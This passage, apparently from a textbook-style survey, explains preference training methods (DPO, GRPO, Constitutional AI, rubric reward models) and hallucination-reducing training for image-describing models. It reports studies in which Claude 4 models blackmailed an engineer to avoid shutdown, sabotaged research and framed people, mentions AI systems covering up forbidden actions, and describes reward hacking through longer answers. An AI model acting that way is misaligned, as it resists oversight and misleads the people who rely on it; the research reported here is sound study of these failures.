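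Of the nineteen labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. About 96% of the data was in English. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so one can seldom tell from the data where labellers would have disagreed.

The test with new labellers addresses only part of this concern. These labellers had not gone through the screening, but they came from the same vendors and judged the same kinds of prompts. Their agreement shows that the model had learned more than the habits of 40 individuals, but it provides little evidence about the preferences of people who would never do this work.

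A common criticism of RLHF is that one reward model can't represent people who want different things. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and the policy initially writes both equally often. The fitted difference in reward is 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by e^(0.41/0.02), or several hundred million, so it almost never writes the gentle one. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves the policy in the same direction. A larger and more representative group of labellers would make the 60% estimate more accurate, but the other 40% still wouldn't get the answer they prefer.

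Ouyang and colleagues accept that no system can suit everyone at once. They suggest giving more weight to the people an answer affects most, or training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. Both options require someone to decide which groups to consider, and a model adapted to one group can still affect others.

Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may also choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Adding labellers would not solve this if they all saw the same misleading view.

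## Alternatives to the original feedback procedure

InstructGPT's procedure needs human rankings, a reward model, a value network and a policy that keeps generating new answers during training. Developers have since found ways to do without each of these. They can also combine these methods, for example by dropping the value network and getting the rewards from an AI judge.

### Training directly on preference pairs

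Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. As a formula, the ideal policy for that goal is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that the policy started from, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many answers. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

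r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss, with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

L = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

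Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The preferred answer is then 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

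Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−margin). The weight is 0.38 in this example and would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.5, so pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in two experiments. In the first, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier's score was the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods have the same ideal policy, so the gap reflects how well each run approached it. In the second, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated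 DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

The third experiment, on dialogue, had no useful PPO result for comparison. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but couldn't find a prompt or setting that made it better than an untuned base model. It is therefore unclear how good the PPO runs of the time were.

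Two 2024 studies tuned PPO more carefully and found that it outperformed DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) found that PPO did better on every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) found smaller gaps, of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. It also found that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A team with limited time may therefore gain more from improving its preference data than from switching to PPO.

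DPO's main weakness is that it learns only from the answers in the dataset, which the current policy may never generate. The loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58, although the policy now generates the preferred answer half as often. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody has compared. Unlike DPO, PPO would start to sample those answers during training and score them with the reward model, though not always correctly.

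The mismatch is greater when another model wrote the dataset's answers, because the pairs then contain few of the mistakes that the policy makes. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model, which brings the policy closer to the data. A developer can also sample new pairs from the policy between rounds of DPO and have them labelled, but this brings back much of the work that DPO was supposed to save.

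DPO is a good choice for a team that has a fixed set of reliable comparisons, preferably of its own model's answers, and little computing power. It needs only two networks, and the team can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training. PPO or another method that generates answers during training is better for a team that has the computing power to do so and a reward that stays accurate as the policy changes.

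### Judging each answer against its group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's sampling and reward but drops the value network. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for a model that solves mathematics problems.

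In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value network's estimate. The advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers to a problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update uses PPO's clipped objective and gives each token the advantage of its whole answer, so training makes every step of a wrong answer less likely, including the correct steps before the mistake.

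If GRPO samples four answers to a prompt and only one is right, that answer's advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. GRPO therefore needs prompts that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

Subtracting the group's mean suits a learned reward model, because the model is trained by comparing answers to the same prompt and its scores are hard to compare across prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because small errors in the scores can then influence training as much as real differences in quality. If the reward model gives scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, although the four answers scored almost the same.

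GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so the advantages depend only on the answers' scores. For each token, the loss includes β(q − ln q − 1), where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, q is 0.5 and the term is about 0.19β.

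DeepSeek tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on mathematics. It used about 144,000 English questions, 64 answers to each and a learned reward model.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Chinese translations of word problems (MGSM-zh) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
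| Chinese school problems (CMATH) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The training questions were related to the first two tests, so the gains on the Chinese tests suggest that the improvement generalized. But the table only compares GRPO with no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether a group average works better than a value network that uses the same amount of compute.

DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general-purpose model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method is also appealing because researchers haven't established good practices for training value networks based on language models. The table compares the three methods.

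| Method | Networks used in training | Answers written during training | Credit within an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | One or more per prompt | Estimated for each token |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model, and a reward model unless a program computes the reward | Several per prompt | Equal for all tokens |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | None | One comparison for the whole answer |

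The equal credit matters more as answers get longer. In a task with hundreds of steps, a single score at the end reveals little about which step went wrong, and sampling many complete attempts takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers favour value networks for such tasks. Another option is a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. In DeepSeek's version of GRPO for this case, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. But step-by-step labels from people are expensive. Developers can estimate them by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it succeeds, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates are often worse than human labels.

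For short tasks with a clear result, where generating a few dozen answers is affordable, GRPO is usually the simpler choice.

### AI judges and written rules

DPO and GRPO change how a model learns from judgments, but they still need a source for those judgments. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with judgments from a model that follows written principles. People still labeled helpfulness.

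The first phase is supervised. A model that has learned to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The developers then prompt it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. For example, when asked how to read a partner's messages in secret, the model might first explain how, then criticise that answer for violating the partner's privacy, and then rewrite it to decline and suggest a conversation instead. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune a model on the final rewrites.

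In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then apply reinforcement learning as before. People write a short list of principles instead of tens of thousands of harmlessness labels. To change what counts as harmful, the developers can edit the list and generate the labels again, whereas InstructGPT's labellers would have had to redo their work.

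OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used an AI judge more narrowly. The company's technical report describes rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that provide an extra reward on some of the training prompts. A classifier takes up to three inputs: the policy's answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the prompt. A rubric can ask it to sort the answer into one of four classes:

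- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that doesn't refuse

The policy received a reward for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. Both rewards are necessary, because a policy rewarded only for refusing can get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The separate class for badly written refusals also lets the developer reward a short, clear refusal more than a lecture, which a simple distinction between safe and unsafe answers would not allow.

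In 2025 and 2026, several developers extended written rubrics to tasks unrelated to safety. They use generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a score or choosing an answer. For a request to explain a notice clause to a tenant, the rubric might award 5 points for the correct notice period, 5 for adding no invented duties, 2 for plain language and 1 for staying under 100 words. An answer that is correct and plain but too long would score 12 out of 13. The developer can see which item lost the point, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a single number.

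Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) judged pairs of its own answers against such rubrics, and the company used tasks with checkable answers to keep the model's judgments accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a separate rubric for each prompt. Kimi K2.5 (2026) used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, partly to make it harder for the policy to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

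AI judges have systematic preferences of their own, and measuring how often they agree with people may not reveal them. Rafailov and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 to choose between summaries from DPO and PPO, wording the request to GPT-4 in two ways.

| Judge | Chose DPO's summary | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the main points better | 47% | 70% |
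| GPT-4, also asked which summary is more concise | 54% | 67% |

With the first wording, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, yet it rated PPO narrowly ahead of DPO, while people preferred DPO. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With 272 human responses, DPO's 47% win rate is too close to 50% to show that PPO was better, but its gap from the human figure is large enough to matter. A policy trained on these judgments would have learned to write longer summaries.

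A judge can also miss the same errors as the policy, particularly if both come from the same model family. Yang and colleagues describe attempts to reduce such failures by combining the votes of several reward models. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

AI judges are most useful when people can write down what they want but cannot produce nearly enough labels themselves. Human labels are better for qualities that are hard to put into words, and developers who use an AI judge still need some human labels to test it.

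### Training on cases or on reasons

A model can learn from rubrics or preference labels which answers are better without learning why, and it may then behave differently in situations that its training didn't cover. In fictional tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all the feedback training for good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the models used tools and acted on their own.

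The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, keeping only the responses in which the model did nothing wrong. Next, they had a model write the responses under extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the dilemma. In a third dataset, a person faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how Claude should behave and why. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

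| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on responses with ethical reasoning made far more difference than having the right action in every example. Some comparisons gave similar results when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. But the extra instructions also asked for honesty, deference and respect for rules, and they probably changed more than the explanations. The experiment therefore supports training on better responses more firmly than it supports the claim that the reasons make them better.

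The advice data provides stronger evidence that learning carries over, because the model never had to act in those conversations. It also led to the best overall score on a broader audit of behaviour. The subject of the data alone was not enough. When the researchers left out the last step of producing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no added data.

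Training models on both documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unneeded tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats made reinforcement learning slightly more effective on the tests, which suggests that variety in the training data matters too.

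Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the company's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. He is discussing alignment training in general and doesn't compare training on reasons with training on cases, but his caution is a reason to be careful with the low rates in the table, which come from three kinds of test.

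Results are more encouraging for failures that developers can define and measure in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, each method targeted a known problem, and developers cannot target a failure that nobody has thought of.

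Kutasov and colleagues advise against training directly on tests meant to represent a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

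## Preference training for answers about images

A model describing a photo of a kitchen might mention a kettle on the stove when the stove is empty. This is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that the image does not support. Anyone who reads the description without the photo will probably believe it, because kitchens usually have kettles. Preference training can make such errors much rarer, but if the judges reward answers that merely sound observant, it can leave them as common as before or make them more common.

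### Where the kettle comes from

Models invent objects partly because they learn from text which things go together, so "kettle" is a probable word in a description of a kitchen whatever the photo shows. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect. For each of four kinds of scene, it took the ten most common objects and compared how often models invented them in that scene and in images overall. For living-room objects, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 25.2% overall to 41.8% in living rooms. The rate for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. The rise was smaller in kitchens, from 18.9% to 23.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 4.6% to 5.7% for GPT-4V. The effect is common but not universal, since one model, Qwen-VL, invented typical bathroom objects less often in bathrooms than in images overall.

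Habit influences a model's answers most when its perception is weak, as when it misreads a receipt or miscounts jars. Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen the tendency to guess. As Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, the people who write example answers don't know what the model can make out in a picture. If an example mentions a kettle too small for the model to detect, learning to imitate that answer teaches the model to state things it has no evidence for.

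The fine-tuning data also contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples from captions, so some details are guesses. Developers often crop training images at random to add variety, which can remove an object, such as a kettle, that the caption still mentions. When Yu and colleagues allowed cropping in their own training, the share of answers with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, although invented objects became slightly rarer.

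A judge who prefers long, fluent answers can make all this worse. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance. The longer answer looks more helpful, and checking twenty claims against a photo is tedious. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a photo shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas, and the reference answer includes the inference that the photo was taken at an airport in Houston. After feedback training, their model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two large airports, and the sign doesn't show which one this is. Sun and colleagues nonetheless present the model's answer as more helpful.

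### Counting hallucinations

In Object HalBench, a model writes detailed descriptions of photos, and a program compares the objects in each description with labels that people gave the photo. The response-level rate is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. The mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are invented. If ten descriptions contain 80 object mentions, and five of those mentions, spread across four descriptions, are invented, the response-level rate is 40% and the mention-level rate is 6.25%. The labels come from COCO, a photo collection with 80 labelled kinds of object. Kettles are not among them, so the program would probably miss an invented kettle. It also doesn't check colours, numbers or positions. When people corrected model answers for RLHF-V, only 41% of the corrections concerned objects, while 20% concerned positions and 17% numbers.

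POPE, another test, asks yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a kettle in the image. The answers are easy to score, but Sun and colleagues found that a model's answers sometimes didn't match its longer descriptions, so they built MMHal-Bench. It has 96 open questions, all chosen because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them, and some ask about things that aren't in the picture. GPT-4 scores the answers from zero to six without the image, using a reference answer and a list of the objects. In a check on two models, GPT-4's judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4's scoring unreliable because the written information left out too much of each image, so they had people judge the answers instead. On a set of 146 questions that includes these 96, people found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers.

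All these measures can favour a model that says less, because a minimal answer such as "This is a kitchen" contains no false claim. Developers therefore also need a measure of helpfulness or coverage. Sun and colleagues recommend LLaVA-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers.

### Giving the reward model the facts

LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues built in 2023, was an early attempt to apply the full RLHF procedure to answers about images. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and used helpfulness only to break ties. The developers then trained a reward model and optimised the policy with PPO.

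In early runs, the reward model often failed to detect the policy's hallucinations because both had started from the same kind of fine-tuned model and had the same weak perception. The developers therefore gave the reward model extra text during both training and scoring, usually five captions that people had written for the photo. If all five describe a bare stove, the reward model can penalise an answer that mentions a kettle, without having to detect anything in the image itself. The reward also included penalties for long answers and for choosing the wrong option on questions with a known answer.

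The table gives results for the version with 7 billion parameters. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability with images.

| Training | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.9 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with facts and penalties | 51.4 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the general quality rating by seven points but did not change the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this reward hacking to longer answers. Adding facts improved the hallucination score to 2.1 out of 6, which is still poor, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. The captions are also incomplete. Five short sentences rarely list everything in a kitchen, so a real kettle that nobody mentioned may look like an invented one.

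A better starting model mattered more than preference training. In the human evaluation for RLHF-V, 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training.

### Correcting the answer instead of ranking it

Ranking two long descriptions of an image is difficult when they contain different errors, such as an invented kettle in one and a wrong number of chairs in the other. The ranking also doesn't show which words were wrong. For RLHF-V, people rewrote only the faulty segments of an answer, so "a kettle on the stove" might become "an empty stove". The original and corrected answers form a preference pair that differs in facts but hardly in length or style, so the policy has few irrelevant features to learn. The dataset has about 1,400 such answers, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections each.

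Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives the corrected tokens more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with:

(1/N) [ Σ_unchanged ln p + γ Σ_corrected ln p ]

Here p is the probability of each token, γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 4 corrected tokens, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 6% to 25%.

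Training took less than an hour on eight chips. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of answers that people judged to contain any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that second drop came before training on the corrections, when fine-tuning on an older set of short questions and answers written by people lowered the figure to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrected tokens contributed little, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a difference of three answers on 146 questions.

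### Letting a model check one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human correctors with an open model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a language model splits each answer into separate factual claims. A program turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a kettle on the stove?", and a second model answers it from the image. An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes", so an answer with one rejected claim is preferred over an answer with three when the two form a DPO pair. The developers also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which differed by less than a word on average, and repeated the procedure with new answers as the policy improved.

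Pairs made by splitting the answers agreed with human judgment 96.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% when the same model judged whole answers. After training on the split-answer pairs, 20.6% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 53.1% after training on the whole-answer pairs. The rate without any preference training was almost the same as the latter, so a judge that agreed with humans two-thirds of the time was of practically no use here.

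Training on the policy's own answers also helped. In a separate comparison, the rate was 10.1% with the policy's own answers, all sampled under the same conditions, and 28.5% with the human corrections from RLHF-V, which were based on another model's answers. This fits DPO's general weakness on answers the policy would not write itself.

In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's score on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, below GPT-4V's 13.6%. A 12-billion-parameter model that checked its own claims reached 4.5%. Lower scores mean fewer false claims, but the benchmark doesn't account for useful ones. When a judge compared the smaller model's answers with GPT-4V's, it preferred the smaller model's 47.2% of the time for trustworthiness and only 22.5% of the time overall.

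### A larger set of human comparisons

These early experiments used small models and concentrated on hallucination. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, asked whether human preferences could improve a model more broadly. They selected 30,000 prompts from 10 million, covering photos, charts, mathematics, video and safety, and collected answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. Each question that called for a long answer took over eight minutes on average. If all the answers to a prompt were bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they added deliberate errors to one. This produced about 120,000 preference pairs.

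The developers used the annotators' written reasons to train a reward model that critiques an answer, then uses the critique to score it. The annotators' notes were short, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques for training. The developers tested several versions of the model on 170 pairs from the same dataset. In the last column, a prompt counts as correct only if the model gets every pair for it right.

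| Judge | Single pairs | All pairs for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' notes | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| The same, with a human critique supplied at the test | 93% | 87% |

The last row shows that most remaining errors came from the critiques and few from the scoring. However, the reward model's advantage over GPT-4o did not carry over to VL-RewardBench, a benchmark that other researchers built, where the reward model averaged 50.2% and GPT-4o averaged 62.4%.

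For the policy, Zhang and colleagues used DPO with a different β for each pair:

β(δ) = β₀ [ 1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ)) ]

δ is the difference between the two answers' reward scores, and w and k are constants. With β₀ at 0.1 and both constants at 0.5, a narrow difference of 0.2 gives a β of 0.105 and a wide one of 4 gives 0.143. At the start of training, the size of a pair's update is proportional to β, so clear preferences count for more.

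After this training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision won 37.2% of comparisons in a conversation test, up from 15.2%, and its score for reading text rose from 62.3 to 69.3. Its average score on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. Training on a broad mix of preferences evidently improves many things a little without eliminating hallucination, whereas RLHF-V and RLAIF-V used only preference pairs that targeted hallucination.

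| Method | Who or what judges | Form of the feedback | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers, then a reward model with captions | 10,000 comparisons | 38.1% afterwards |
| RLHF-V | People | 1,400 corrected answers | 50.5% to 12.2% |
| RLAIF-V | An open model | Yes-or-no checks of single claims | 54.5% to 10.5% |
| MM-RLHF | More than 50 annotators | 120,000 comparisons with reasons | 44.0% to 41.7% |

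The starting models and some details of the tests differ, so the changes within a row are more informative than the differences between rows.

Zhang and colleagues also tried pairs made from eight of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, and got much smaller gains than from the human-labelled pairs. On hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were often wrong. The apparent conflict with RLAIF-V may come from the difference in tasks, since a model that describes a kitchen several times will probably leave out the kettle at least once, and the judge can then prefer a more complete description. Stronger models had also written the answers in the human-labelled pairs, so the comparison changed both the source of the answers and the method of ranking them.

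### Learning the preference without the picture

DPO can also teach a policy to favor certain wording regardless of the image. Suppose the rejected answer mentions a kettle and the preferred one describes an empty stove. The label is correct only because this photo shows no kettle, but the policy can lower the DPO loss by making "kettle" less likely in every description, including those of photos that show one. If preferred answers also tend to be longer or more cautious, the policy can learn to write that way without using the image.

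In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this fault by training two copies of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the same 10,000 preference pairs, one with the images and one without. The copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench, so whatever DPO had taught the model came from the text. Training on more pairs did not help either.

Their remedy adds preference pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. One version has the true image m, and the other has an altered image m′, a random crop of less than 20% of the original. With y for the preferred answer and x for the question, the extra loss is:

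L = −ln σ( β ln( π(y|m, x) / π_ref(y|m, x) ) − β ln( π(y|m′, x) / π_ref(y|m′, x) ) )

If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. The policy can lower the loss only by responding differently to the two images. Ordinary DPO can make both answers less likely, so a second addition, the anchor, pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more likely than it is under the reference model. The table shows the results for Bunny. The last column, from a third test, is the share of the objects in a photo that the model mentions.

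| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an invented object | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| DPO with image contrast and anchor | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |

Without the image contrast, the rate of descriptions with an invented object went back up to 40.3%. Without the anchor it was 34.3%, so the contrast accounted for most of the improvement. Using an unrelated photo as the altered image was much less effective, at 40.7%, probably because the two images are too easy to tell apart. The score rose most on questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the image, from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17. Coverage dropped, which shows that some of the improvement came from saying less.

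The experiment used two small models and one dataset, in which twelve different models had written the answers. A policy can learn differences in style between those models without seeing the images. Pairs of the RLHF-V type contain fewer such cues, but a policy could still learn from them which details are usually wrong. Repeating the training without images is an easy way to check any preference dataset. If the results hardly change, the model has learned little from the pairs about using the images.

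### Building a reward model for images

Developers who want to use reinforcement learning on such answers need a reward model that can compare claims with an image. They usually test it on benchmarks of preference pairs. VL-RewardBench covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,000 pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and code. The MM-RLHF benchmark has the 170 pairs mentioned above. Getting every pair for a prompt right is much harder than getting a single pair right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of six independent pairs gets all six right only 53% of the time.

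Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the main choices one by one in *BaseReward*, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model as the base. They began with the form of the output, training every version on the same preference data.

| Output of the reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| A score | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| A critique, then a score | 62.8 | 63.9 |
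| The number of the better answer | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Long written reasoning, then the number (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 |

Critiques had helped in MM-RLHF, but here they lowered performance on one benchmark, probably because GPT-4o wrote them from scratch, whereas in MM-RLHF it only expanded notes by people who had studied the image. Which type is best also depends on the benchmark. Long reasoning did far better on safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and on code, while the plain score did better on general questions in VL-RewardBench. The plain score is also much faster to compute, so the developers chose it.

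They then varied the layers that turn the model's final vector into a score. One layer gave 71.2% on VL-RewardBench, and two layers with a smooth activation function called SiLU gave 76.5%. Three, four and five layers gave 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. There is no obvious reason why five layers should beat four, so chance may account for a few points of these differences. Adjusting scores for answer length during training did not improve results.

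The choice of data had larger effects. These reward models each trained on a single dataset:

| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination part of VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 92.4 | 65.3 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 95.5 | 69.8 |
| Tulu-3 (text only) | 65,000 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| Olmo-2 (text only) | 378,000 | 57.6 | 71.4 |

Reward models trained on text-only preferences did as well as those trained on image preferences on Multimodal RewardBench, which contains many mathematics and safety questions. A reward model can learn from text what a sound argument or a harmful request looks like. But on hallucination the same models were not far above chance, since no text-only pair requires comparing an answer with an image. A developer therefore needs both kinds of data. Adding image preferences did not improve judgments of plain text, for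 which Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate reward model.

Model size mattered less. Increasing it from 3 to 32 billion parameters raised the average over the three image benchmarks from 77.9 to 81.1. The final BaseReward model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.8 million pairs. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 91.8% on the MM-RLHF benchmark. Its training mix included other comparisons from MM-RLHF, which probably made that benchmark easier.

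### Carrying judgment over from text to images and video

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, relied on text much more heavily, because text preferences are plentiful and labelled image preferences are scarce. Their reward model, based on the open model InternVL3.5, reasons in writing and then names the better answer. It gets a reward when its choice matches the label. Training moves from text to images in stages:

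1. The model learns the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, then practises on 400,000 text preferences.
2. It practises on 20,000 examples in which captions by GPT-5 stand in for the images or videos. It then learns to produce the caption and the reasoning when it receives only the image.
3. It practises on 20,000 examples with the real images and videos.

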